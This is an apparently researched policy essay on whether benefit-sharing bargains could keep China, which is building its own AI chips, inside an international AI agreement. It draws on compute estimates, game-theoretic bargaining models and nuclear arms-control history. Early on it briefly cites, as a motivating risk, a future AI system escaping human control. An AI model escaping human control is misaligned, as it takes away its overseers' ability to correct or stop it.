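# Benefit-sharing bargains to keep a state that makes its own AI chips inside an international AI agreement

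## What the bargain is and which state it is meant to keep in

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) needs a way to hold its members to their promises, and several proposals rely on computer chips. The most capable AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips, and companies in the United States and a few allied countries make the best ones, so a government that broke the agreement could lose its supply. That threat weakens once a member can make its own chips.

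One possible substitute is an inducement, a benefit that one state (the supplier) offers another (the recipient) on condition that the recipient accepts or keeps to limits. From the 1950s, the United States similarly offered help with civilian nuclear reactors to states that promised to use it peacefully. Could a bargain of this kind keep a state that makes its own AI chips inside an AI agreement? China is the main case, because it has both strong AI companies and a government determined to build a complete chip industry.

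### Why AI agreements lean on chips

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Running a trained model also takes compute, and more users require more of it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and training one requires tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

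Proposals for international limits focus on frontier models because the most serious risks would probably appear there first. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes two such risks. A future model might help someone build a biological weapon, or a system that pursues complex goals with little supervision might escape human control.

Export controls are rules by which a government bans the sale of certain goods abroad or requires a licence for it. Chip denial means refusing, or threatening to refuse, to sell a state AI chips or the tools to make them. The United States applies export controls to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, chiefly targeting China, but it has done so inconsistently. Bauerle Danzman (2026) reports in *A Strategy of Extraction* that the Trump administration let the chip designers Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in August 2025 in return for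 15% of the revenue, and by December had approved sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200.

Chip denial would enforce an agreement roughly as follows. Members promise to keep training below some limit, or to release a model only after safety tests, and regulators monitor the large data centres. If a member cheats, the others stop selling it chips, its existing stock ages, and its developers fall behind. The structure of the chip industry favoured this plan in 2024. By O'Keefe's account, the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce them.

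A state with its own chip factories has less to fear from a cut-off, because it would lose only the difference between the chips it could have bought and the chips it can make.

### Two meanings of chip independence

The size of that difference for China depends on what independence means. A state is chip-independent if it can supply its AI developers with chips made at home, even if it has fewer or worse chips than its rivals. Matching a rival's total compute is much harder. China is moving quickly towards chip independence but remains far from parity with its rivals.

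Market forecasts support the first half of that statement. In August 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese companies to capture 90% of China's market for AI accelerators, the chips that run AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's share of that market at 66% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and expected 8% for 2026. TrendForce put Nvidia's 2025 share higher, at 55%, but both firms expected it to fall. In *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, also expects much of China's compute in the coming years to come from domestic chips.

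Epoch AI instead compared how much compute Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produce. It measured this in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's processing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, a model that first shipped in 2022.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
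| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has a rated speed roughly a seventh as high. Together, that gives Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia's compute, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC can.

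Both findings can be true because they are shares of different totals. TrendForce's 90% is a share of the chips that buyers in China obtain, while Epoch AI's 4% is measured against Nvidia's worldwide production. Washington's export controls and Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips have been reducing the foreign part of China's supply. Domestic companies can therefore win nearly all of the Chinese market even though it is undersupplied.

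Some rough arithmetic on TrendForce's figures shows how this could happen. Of the 4 million accelerators that reached the Chinese market in 2025, about 1.6 million came from makers other than Nvidia and AMD, nearly all of them Chinese. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If all domestic shipments grew by 83%, they would reach about 3 million. If those chips made up 90% of the market, the whole market would be about 3.3 million chips, fewer than in 2025. China would have become more independent while receiving fewer new chips. This is only a rough estimate because the growth forecast does not cover every kind of chip, but Tom's Hardware also doubts that Chinese vendors can ship enough to meet demand.

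Market share is also a poor guide to what developers would choose if they could. CEIAS reports that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training, partly because its software is more mature. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but the training run failed even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

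Epoch AI's comparison covers only Huawei and Nvidia, but each country has other chip designers. Huawei accounted for about half of the Chinese accelerators in TrendForce's 2025 count. Doubling Huawei's 2026 output to allow for its domestic competitors would still leave the Chinese total below 8% of Nvidia's output, before counting any other American company.

Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, about 510,000 depend on foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and calculates that on Chinese HBM alone Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.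 Chip denial has therefore become much less effective for finished chips, but it is still quite effective for memory and chipmaking machines.

A state with so little compute can still pose a problem for an AI agreement. The ratio between rivals matters most in a race for the best models, but a state's absolute amount of compute matters more for a ceiling on training. Huawei's output in 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips. With workable software, a state at 4% of its rival's compute could still break the ceiling. Epoch AI also sketches an optimistic case for Chinese memory production in which Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's output in 2026. The frontier will have advanced by then, but negotiators might not have changed a limit they set in 2026.

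China's chip shortage also makes a bargain conceivable, because a state with some chips, but too few, has a use for others' models and data centres.

### What one state can share with another

Most of the existing work on this subject uses the term "benefit sharing". Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define it as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits. They distinguish three forms:

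- sharing the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, technical talent and information about training methods;
- sharing access to advanced AI systems, through user applications, through an interface that lets other software call on a model, or through models that anyone may download;
- sharing money, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue.

These forms differ in what the recipient keeps if it later breaks the agreement. It would keep money, chips, trained engineers and model weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model without the supplier. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can monitor its use or cut it off. O'Keefe pointed out in 2024 that a badly designed scheme would let a state leave the agreement and keep the compute and the weights. A good scheme would have to be valuable to the recipient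 and robust to its defection. These requirements conflict, because a careful government will least want to rely on the benefits that are easiest to withdraw.

Dennis and colleagues also list five challenges. They had poorer countries chiefly in mind, and several of the challenges look harder when the recipient makes its own chips and models. Benefit sharing may be redundant if AI's benefits would spread through the market anyway, and a state with capable AI companies already has many of them. It may be intractable because the parties' interests compete. It may increase risks, either by spreading dangerous capabilities or by making a race closer, and a recipient with skilled developers can do more with whatever it receives. The strategic goals of leading states may constrain it, and Dennis and colleagues point to export controls, which restrict the resources that a generous scheme would share.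 The supplier may also use the benefit for coercion. For the supplier, this looks more like the purpose of the bargain than a defect, because being able to withdraw the benefit puts pressure on the recipient, and the recipient will know this.

In a narrower sense, benefit sharing means giving other states access to the gains from AI without much changing the balance of power, for example by letting foreign hospitals use a medical model on the supplier's own servers. Power sharing gives another state capabilities or decision rights that do change the balance, such as the weights of the best available model or a veto over its release.

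The boundary between benefits and power is blurred and depends on the recipient. A transfer of one million H100-equivalents would take about 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which the supplier could probably spare, but for China it would exceed Huawei's entire output that year. Because of this imbalance, the supplier would give up little by offering compute, but delivering it would be risky. The imbalance also suggests why benefits alone may not be enough, since a government that gives up something as important as its own frontier AI programme may reasonably want power in return.

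### Who has proposed such bargains, and to whom

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (July 2024) proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and coordinate, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing, to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy while containing its dangers. Sharing benefits would compensate states for the burden of regulation, and denying chips to non-members would keep them from ignoring the rules. A member that failed to comply would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

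America's democratic allies in Asia and Europe form the core of the plan, because together they control the chip supply chain. The benefits go especially to members in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which could choose among subsidised models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wanted these countries to help write the terms, and warned that the plan might have to compete with Chinese technological aid that came with fewer conditions. For most of the essay, China is therefore a competitor for the recipients' loyalty. O'Keefe addressed the possibility that China would succeed in building its own chip industry only at the end, concluding that the plan would then be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The only reason O'Keefe gave why China might join was the shared interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

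Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also made the comparison with Atoms for Peace in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the essay's plan, a coalition of democracies would deny chips to its adversaries and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. The adversaries would accept the same bargain last, once they were isolated and outmatched. A China that makes its own chips disrupts this sequence because its chip industry protects it from isolation.

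Later work was aimed at much the same countries. Dennis and colleagues counted China and the United States among the "frontier AI states" that might provide benefits, and saw the recipients as mainly low- and middle-income countries. When the Trump administration was preparing to replace its predecessor's rule on chip exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, advised it to use chips as leverage and to treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably. On China, Carnegie advised it to do more against smuggling.

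In 2026 the discussion turned towards China itself, as people inside the AI companies began to call for "pacing", deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies backed a July letter urging the US government to prepare for pacing through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP itself recommended using the government's AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. In September, 17 senators asked President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came closest to naming an inducement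 when it listed shared AI research among the possible results of the talks.

Amodei's proposals of the same year show that a call for coordination can offer the other side very little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step, asking the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China would be negotiating about restraint while still being denied chips. This fits Amodei's position at Davos in January, where, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei likened supplying AI chips to China to supplying nuclear weapons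 to North Korea.

Other authors look for ways to slow AI development in China without an inducement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the argument that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models available to them would be less capable. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

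A more radical offer would be for the United States to restrain its own AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* presents an example agreement to postpone AI that far exceeds human ability until developers can build it safely. The paper lists the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks, but accepts it on the grounds that a race would be more dangerous. In the terms set out above, this offer is closer to power sharing than to benefit sharing, although no technology need be transferred.

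### Why a capable rival is a different audience

A country with no frontier developers gives up little when it promises not to train frontier models, and it may gain services it could not otherwise afford. But China would be limiting programmes its companies already run, and it could get many of the same benefits from those companies. The supplier's offer therefore has to be better than what China can build alone, and stay better for as long as the agreement is supposed to last.

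A state's rank in AI also matters. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An agreement that froze the present distribution of compute might do that, however generous its benefits. A poor country that receives subsidised models was not competing for first place, so it loses no standing by accepting the same terms.

China's chip policy gives some indication of how Beijing might treat an offer of access to foreign AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the drive for a domestic supply chain long predates American restrictions on AI chips, and that Beijing has signalled that customers must keep using Huawei products, with foreign chips covering what Chinese companies cannot produce. If Beijing took the same view of foreign models, it would accept them as a stopgap and expect its own developers to replace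 them. The inducement would then be strongest at the start and weaken as Chinese AI improved. The United States might offset some of this by relaxing export controls, but that would supply the compute that the agreement was meant to limit.

Three inducements remain plausible between states in this position. The first is access to frontier models, which would let the recipient's scientists, companies and public services use the supplier's best systems. This is safest if the supplier hosts the models itself. The second is joint research on how to keep powerful AI under control and how to check that each side observes the limits. The third is a compute consortium, which would give the recipient a part in a computing facility or AI project that several states own, pay for or govern together.

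## What bargaining models say about paying a capable state to hold back

Each of these inducements would go to a state that could take the benefit and break the agreement anyway. Political scientists have studied the same problem for nuclear weapons using game theory, which works out each side's best move given what the other will do. The most useful model here comes from William Spaniel of the University of Pittsburgh, who began work on it in 2009 after watching President Obama urge Iran to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme. Spaniel found that such a deal could work, although he recalls in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that he had set out to prove the opposite, on the grounds that strong states have no reason to negotiate with weak ones.

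### Earning concessions for a weapon that nobody builds

In a "butter-for-bombs" agreement, one state (the supplier) makes concessions and the other (the recipient) agrees not to build nuclear weapons. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models this as a game played over periods, such as years, with no fixed end. The two states disagree over how to divide something valuable, such as territory or influence. In each period the supplier proposes a division, and the recipient can accept it, fight over it or start building the weapon. Building costs money, and the supplier may attack before the weapon is ready. If the supplier does not attack, the recipient can demand a larger share from then on, because with the weapon it would do better in a war.

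Even a state that has built the weapon ends up with some division of the disputed goods. The supplier can work out that division and offer it now, which leaves the recipient nothing to gain by building. Spaniel points out that the supplier can offer slightly less, because a recipient that does not build saves the cost of building. This saving makes both sides better off with a deal than without one.

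The recipient could accept the concessions and still build, secretly or openly. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) explains why the recipient may choose not to, even if neither side trusts the other. Under the deal, it does better in every period than it would if it were unable to build, and it avoids the expense of building. Building would bring it a somewhat larger share, but the gain would not cover the cost. The supplier keeps paying because the recipient would start building if the payments stopped.

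Spaniel finds that the supplier needs to offer concessions only when building would be worthwhile for the recipient and the supplier cannot credibly threaten a preventive war, meaning an attack to stop the recipient from becoming stronger. If the threat is credible, or if building is too expensive to be worthwhile, the recipient does not build and gets nothing for its restraint.

In an AI agreement, "building" would mean running a frontier programme above the agreed limit. The cost is the chips, electricity and engineers, and the gain is a stronger position in later disputes over trade, technology and security. Chip denial works by making this cost very high. A domestic chip industry lowers it, so a state that would have held back without payment now has to be paid to do so.

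### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for China or the United States. Two states divide 1 unit of value in each period. The recipient gets 0.2 if there is no deal and it doesn't build. If it builds, it loses *k* once and gets 0.5 in every period after that. Both states value a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit today, so the discount factor, *d*, is 0.9.

Let *x* be the recipient's total share under a deal, including the 0.2 it would get anyway. Receiving *x* for ever is worth *x*/(1 − *d*), or 10*x*. If the recipient breaks the deal, it collects *x* once more, pays *k*, and gets 0.5 from the next period on, which is worth 4.5 today. It therefore keeps the deal as long as 10*x* is at least *x* − *k* + 4.5. Rearranged, the lowest share that holds it is

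*x* = 0.5 − *k*(1 − *d*)/*d*

or 0.5 − *k*/9 with these numbers.

| Cost of building, *k* | Lowest share that holds the recipient | Supplier's total value with that share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 (no extra payment) | 8.0 | The recipient does not build |
| 1 | 0.39 | 6.1 | The supplier pays |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 5.4 | The supplier pays, but gains little |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5.1 | The supplier lets the recipient build |

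If building costs more than 2.7, the recipient would not build even without a payment. The lower end of the range depends on what the supplier would get without a deal. It would keep 0.8 in the present period, the recipient would build, and the supplier would then get 0.5 in each later period. That is worth 5.3 to the supplier, so it will offer the recipient at most 0.47 per period, and a deal is possible only if building costs more than 0.27.

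If building costs 1, the deal leaves the supplier about 0.81 better off than if the recipient had built, and the recipient about 0.19 better off. Together these gains equal 1, the building cost that the deal avoids.

The less it would cost a state to build a weapon, the more it can demand for holding back, because its threat to build is more credible. This holds only up to a point. Duck of Minerva explains that if building is too cheap, the other side loses interest in buying restraint and may attack. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment study reached a similar "Goldilocks" conclusion from the histories of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, in which bargaining power depended on being able to make the explosive material for a bomb. It also describes how Italy pressed Washington for military assistance, and Japan for the return of Okinawa, by threatening to pursue unrestricted civilian nuclear programmes.

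A more patient recipient also needs a larger share, because it puts more weight on the years in which it would enjoy its new power. If the discount factor were 0.95, the share needed at a cost of 1 would be 0.45. Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states that care about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, because they have more to lose if it collapses. But they also have more reason to delay and bargain hard beforehand, since they will live with the terms for a long time. A government that plans its technology policy decades ahead might therefore keep to an agreement reliably but take a very long time to reach one.

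### Why the payment has to continue

Suppose the supplier in the example tries to settle the matter with a single payment. At a cost of 1, the recipient needs about 0.19 per period on top of its usual 0.2, and those extra payments have a present value of 1.89. The supplier pays the 1.89 in advance, and the recipient promises never to build.

The recipient already has the money whether or not it builds, so the money no longer affects its choice. If it keeps its promise, it gets 0.2 per period from now on, worth 2.0. If it builds, it gets 0.2 now, pays 1, and gets 0.5 per period afterwards, for a net value of 3.7. It therefore gains 1.7 by cheating, and would gain the same if the supplier had advanced nothing or twice as much.

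Model weights, chips and know-how delivered when the agreement is signed are lump sums in this sense, while hosted access resembles the continuing payment. A supplier could also split a large transfer into instalments, but each remaining instalment would have to be large enough to keep the recipient in the agreement, and the last one would do so only until it was delivered.

The benefit must also be something the supplier can withhold from this particular recipient. A published medical discovery may be very valuable, but a state that breaks the agreement can still read about it, so the discovery gives the state no extra reason to keep to limits. The same is true of published safety research, though the supplier may still want to publish it so that other countries' AI is safe whether or not they sign anything.

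An ongoing benefit that can be withheld may still be worth too little. In the example, the recipient would still leave if offered 0.35 per period, even though that is much more than 0.2. China would weigh the benefit against the models its own companies would have trained above the limit.

The benefit should not make building cheaper. If it cut the cost of building from 1 to 0.4, the supplier would have to pay about 0.46 instead of 0.39 for the same restraint. AI assistance could lower the cost by helping engineers design chips or by supplying outputs for training a competing model. Staff trained at shared data centres could also go on to run national ones.

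Help that makes building more rewarding is even worse, because the share needed to make the recipient hold back rises by as much as the reward does. If a shared project taught the recipient how to get 0.6 from its own frontier programme instead of 0.5, the lowest share that would make it hold back at a cost of 1 would rise from 0.39 to 0.49. A joint project on military uses of AI might have this effect even if neither side shared any chips.

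Suppliers sometimes give help that makes building easier, and *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* (Spaniel 2022) offers one reason. Nuclear assistance shortens the time the recipient needs to get a weapon, but it also shows donors how skilled the recipient's scientists are. Donors can then judge better what other concessions to offer, and may find this knowledge worth the bargaining power they lose. In the same model, assistance can also cause proliferation. Engineers who work beside Chinese colleagues on AI safety would similarly learn something about the state of Chinese AI, and those colleagues would learn something about AI outside China.

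Another drawback of a standing offer to pay capable states is that it rewards states for becoming more capable. The example takes the cost of building as fixed, but a government can invest in reducing it. Cutting the cost from 1 to 0.4 would earn the recipient about 0.67 in extra payments over time, so it might build chip factories partly to get larger payments. China has stronger reasons for wanting its own chips, but such a bargain would add another.

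### Why deals fail even when both sides could gain

If an affordable payment can keep a state from building, it is hard to explain why any state builds. Spaniel later looked for the explanation in changes over time and in what the supplier does not know.

One such change is in the supplier's willingness to use force. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, considers a state that is safe from attack today but expects the supplier's threat to attack to become credible later. Once it does, the supplier can keep the state from building by threats alone and will stop paying. The state therefore has a "window of opportunity" and must build before it closes. Spaniel applies this to the Soviet Union, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. The United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to fight another war, but Moscow could not count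 on this lasting.

In the worked example, suppose that the recipient's share will fall back to 0.2 from the next period, regardless of any promises. Those future shares are worth 1.8 today. Building now would cost 1 and bring 4.5, a net 3.5, so the recipient is 1.7 better off building. Raising the present period's payment does not change this, because the payment is in effect a lump sum that the recipient can take and still build.

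A fading threat creates the opposite problem, because a supplier that has relied on force would have to start paying once force was no longer credible, and might be tempted to strike before then. War between two nuclear-armed states over a data centre is very unlikely, but cyberattacks, sabotage and tighter export controls are milder ways to interfere with a rival's programme. If Beijing expected Washington to become much better at any of these, it would have a reason to move quickly.

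The recipient may also expect to lose the ability to build for other reasons. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford, described this as a commitment problem. The supplier would like to promise concessions for years to come, but will go back on its word "once proliferation is no longer an option". An AI agreement that required China to close its chip factories as well as limit its training runs could fail in this way, because it would remove the ability that obliged the United States to keep providing benefits. A domestic chip industry makes it less effective to deny China chips, but it also gives China a reason to believe that the benefits will continue.

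Export controls can therefore help or hurt a bargain. They make a frontier AI programme more expensive, which reduces what China would need to be offered to hold back. But controls that threatened to make such a programme impossible within a few years would encourage China to build while it still could.

Uncertainty about the recipient's costs can lead a supplier to offer too little. Suppose the supplier does not know whether building would cost the recipient 1 or 0.4. It can offer 0.46 and be sure of holding the recipient, or offer 0.39 and lose the deal if the cost is 0.4. With the numbers above, the lower offer is better for the supplier on average unless the chance that the cost is 0.4 is greater than two in three. A sensible supplier can therefore run a large risk of losing the deal. For China, one such uncertainty is the future output of high-bandwidth memory, which could greatly change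 the cost of a frontier programme.

### Secret building and the limits of inspection

A recipient might collect its payments while building in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out when a deal survives this temptation. In their model an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections can hold if

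*d*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ *d*λ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

*S* is the surplus from the deal, the most the supplier can offer as a reward. *W* is what the recipient could get once armed, and *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance that the recipient loses it by cheating, either because the supplier detects the attempt or because the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating.

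In another example with invented numbers, an attempt succeeds in a given period with a probability of 0.2, and the supplier's spies detect an unfinished one with a probability of 0.3. Cheating then comes to light in that period, through success or detection, with a probability of 0.44. If inspectors raised the detection rate to 0.8, that probability would be 0.84, and a reward roughly half as large would be enough.

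Inspections can also help by making cheating more expensive. Spaniel argues that inspectors rule out the easiest places to build a weapon, which are usually the cheapest. In an AI agreement, monitoring the largest data centres might force a secret project to spread its chips over many small sites, which would be slower and more expensive. Spaniel calculates that when low building costs would otherwise lead the supplier to attack, raising them can benefit both sides by making a payment worthwhile.

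The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work on the Iraq War Spaniel was criticising, put more weight on what inspectors find out. Spaniel thought that ignorance could not explain the war, since Iraq was opening up to inspectors in the last weeks before the war and Washington ignored this. Debs and Monteiro replied that even if Washington had known that Iraq had no forbidden weapons in March 2003, it could not have been sure of detecting a later attempt to acquire them. Their point seems more important for AI, because a clean inspection of a data centre establishes little about what its owner will train next year, particularly if better methods reduce the compute required.

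In Bas and Coe's model of preventive war, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, better monitoring or measures that delay a programme may encourage proliferation. The watching state attacks only when the weapon seems imminent, so with good intelligence it can probably wait longer, which gives the programme more time to advance.

Coe and Vaynman's main concern is that inspectors may learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to a military base may confirm that it holds no banned weapons but also show how to attack it. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered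 large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

AI data centres are large, but it is hard to tell from outside what the chips are doing. Inspectors who looked inside might learn trade secrets or find military work. An agreement on the number of chips in a building should therefore be easier to reach than one on the content of training runs, although the content is closer to what the parties care about.

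### A supplier too strong to be held to its promise

In Spaniel's model, the supplier pays because the recipient could otherwise build a rival programme and gain from it. If the supplier's own AI improved so much that a rival programme would win the recipient only 0.3 per period instead of 0.5, then with a building cost of 1 the recipient would no longer build, even without a payment. The supplier could then stop paying without losing anything. A recipient that expects this has the same reason to leave early as one that expects to lose its factories.

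This may be the most serious obstacle to an AI bargain between rivals. A state that is well ahead in AI could gain a decisive economic or military advantage, perhaps suddenly, and could then choose whether to deliver the benefits it had promised. The recipient might not be able to protect itself by building its own models early, since a large enough lead would make those nearly worthless too. It could still refuse to slow down from the start, or try to sabotage the leader.

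Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe a related problem with threats. To coerce another state, a government must convince it that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will not. Greater power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so. They tested this by asking Americans to react to an imaginary confrontation with China. Respondents found a more powerful China's threats more credible and its promises of restraint less credible, though a history of restraint made the promises more credible. The respondents were ordinary citizens, not leaders, and judged China from an American point of view, but Chinese officials could well reason the same way about the United States.

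Libya is an awkward precedent for such promises. Before dismantling the country's nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi obtained assurances that Washington would not seek regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably breached those assurances.

One proposed remedy is to proceed in small, reversible steps. China might halt its largest training runs but keep its data centres and research teams, so that it could resume if the benefits stopped. Neither side would lose much from a single broken promise, and each completed step would add to the supplier's record of keeping its promises. The United States tried a staged exchange with North Korea in 1994, but it later collapsed. Reversible steps also increase the payment needed, because a programme that is easy to restart has a low building cost. If restarting cost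 0.4 instead of 1, the supplier would have to pay 0.46 per period instead of 0.39. Small steps also offer little protection against a sudden advance, after which the leader may no longer care about the next step.

Escrow would give the supplier something to lose. The supplier would deposit money or another valuable asset with a third party, which would hand it to the recipient if the supplier broke its word. In the example, a supplier that no longer needed to pay would save 0.19 per period, worth 1.89 in total. The deposit would have to be worth at least that much, which is nearly twice what the two states divide in a single period. The third party would also have to be able to resist the supplier, and the asset would have to keep its value after AI had greatly changed the world. Money might not if the leader had become enormously rich. Chips on the recipient's territory would be harder to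 seize, but they would reduce the recipient's cost of building.

Outside inspectors can report a broken promise but cannot enforce it, so their value to the recipient is early warning. If an international body could see how fast the supplier's models were improving, the recipient could leave the agreement while its own programme still had value. But the supplier would have to open its most advanced laboratories to a rival, which raises the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. They find that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

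States do occasionally accept intrusive inspection. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, which counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, argues that political upheaval inside a rival can make such inspection acceptable. A government that is certain its adversary will cheat sees no point in a deal. If a change in the adversary's politics makes the government unsure, a deal may be worth the risk, provided that inspectors can catch a violation. Vaynman's example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed when each had reason to be unsure what the other would do next. Similar upheaval might lead states to accept oversight of AI, but governments cannot arrange it when they need it.

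All three remedies work best while the two sides remain fairly close. Limits on the supplier's own frontier programme would address the problem more directly, by keeping the supplier from getting so far ahead that its promises no longer bind it. These limits would need their own verification, but the recipient would not need to rely as much on deposits or the supplier's reputation.

### How far to trust the models

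Spaniel's work proves that, contrary to a common assumption, self-interest alone does not mean a state will always take the payment and cheat. But a model cannot show that a particular deal would succeed, because nobody knows the real values of the shares and costs. If China's gain from a frontier programme were twice as large as the United States believed, an offer that looked generous might be too small to work.

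The result also depends on the model's assumptions. In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, Benson and Wen (2010) study a bargain that happens only once. The stronger government cannot see whether the weaker one has armed and does not know how much it wants the weapon. If the weaker government were sure of receiving an offer, it would avoid the expense of arming. But then the stronger government would have no reason to offer anything. A bargain in which one side predictably makes concessions and the other predictably accepts them is therefore not stable, and concessions appear only when the weaker government's behaviour is unpredictable. In Spaniel's game, an unarmed state can still threaten to build next year, so it has something to offer in return for concessions. An AI agreement would resemble Spaniel's game more closely, as long as the recipient kept its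 chips and engineers.

History gives the models only ambiguous support. In *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, Spaniel (2019) notes that more than five times as many states could have developed nuclear weapons as have done so, and credits agreements with the difference. But Spaniel's own theory allows for states that hold back because building costs too much or because they fear attack, and neither group needs a payment. The number of states without weapons therefore doesn't show how many accepted a bargain. Spaniel also tested statistically whether the ability to build brings compliance from other states, which is more relevant to the models.

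The example leaves out that a frontier AI model is soon out of date, whereas a nuclear bomb remains useful for decades. A state that leaves an AI agreement must therefore keep spending to stay at the frontier. This need not change the price of getting it to hold back, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 0.1 in every period is equivalent to paying 1 once. But a state with an existing AI programme can still save money by stopping, whereas a state with a finished bomb has already spent most of the money.

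The bargaining models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. American companies own the AI models that the US government might offer, and a company could withdraw a service for commercial reasons while the government wanted it to continue. Chinese companies might lose from limits that benefited China as a whole, so a payment large enough for the state could still fail if it went to the wrong people.

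## What the Atoms for Peace and NPT texts promised

Governments wrote the nuclear bargain in stages between 1953 and 1968. The documents set out what states without nuclear weapons would receive and what they had to promise in return, and each required more of these states than the last.

### From secrecy to an offer

At first the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secret by default any information about atomic weapons, producing material for them, or using that material to generate power. The law therefore covered civilian reactors as well as bombs.

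In the same year, Washington proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have surrendered the technology to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. One explanation for the plan's failure is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works.

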